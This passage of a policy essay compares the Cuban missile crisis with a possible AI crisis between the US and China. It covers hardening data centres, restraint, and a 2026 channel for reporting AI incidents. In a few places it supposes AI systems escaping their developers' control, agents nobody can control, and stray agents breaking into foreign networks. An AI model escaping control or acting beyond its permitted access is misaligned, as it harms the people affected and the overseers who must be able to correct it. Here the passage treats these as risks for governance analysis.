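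Silos and submarines made the nuclear balance safer after 1962 because they protected each side's ability to retaliate, whereas a hardened data centre protects a project's ability to keep advancing. If AI advances gradually and unevenly, as Mazarr expects, hardening does little harm, since no single project can disarm anyone and there is no good moment to attack. If recursive self-improvement could produce a decisive strategic advantage within months, hardening the data centre would be more like giving Khrushchev time to finish the launch sites in Cuba.

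### Why an AI crisis might be milder

Soviet crews in Cuba could have fired at least some of their missiles at American cities within hours. By contrast, unless the danger was a cyberattack, even a very capable AI system would first have to design something dangerous, and people would then have to build or deploy it. Mazarr thinks many advantages from AI would take years to appear, because scientists must test discoveries and factories must make products. A government facing a rival's AI project would therefore probably have more time to think than Kennedy had. It would also have ways to interfere without killing anyone.

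Both governments might also gain from restraint itself. Khrushchev gave up something useful when he withdrew the missiles, in return for Kennedy's concessions and an escape from war. A country that slowed a reckless AI project would protect itself as well as its rival, because a system that escaped its developers' control could do its first damage at home. The two sides could therefore discuss a shared danger, not only who is ahead. They might still fail to agree, since each would prefer the other to do most of the slowing down.

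### The American–Chinese channel on AI incidents

The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963, after the missile crisis had shown the need for it. The United States and China have started before a crisis over AI. On 25 September 2026, at the end of Xi's visit to Washington, the White House announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a "communication channel" for AI incidents, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). The United States calls the dialogue the Super Intelligence Dialogue, but the Trump administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general. China's Foreign Ministry confirmed both arrangements the next day.

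Bessent has suggested discussing AI agents that nobody can control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to terrorists and other non-state groups, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. Experts interviewed by VOA expect the channel to deal with events such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. The two governments would first have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one tells the other. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks these limited results may be close to the most the two countries can achieve, because China is close enough behind the United States to believe it can catch up.

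Progress since then has been modest. On 11 November, Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reported a speech in which Bessent said the dialogue had begun and the two sides were establishing the channel. He expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. Five days later, the Commerce Department announced the remote-access rule, which China's foreign and commerce ministries opposed. Xi called for closer coordination on AI safety when he met Trump in Shenzhen on 19 November, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

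A working channel would let the US government explain itself quickly if stray American agents broke into a Chinese network. But the Chinese government might not believe the explanation, and neither government is likely to use the channel to admit to sabotage.

After the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said the two presidents had also agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. Neither this agreement nor the narrower 2024 one on nuclear launches limits what a laboratory in either country can build.
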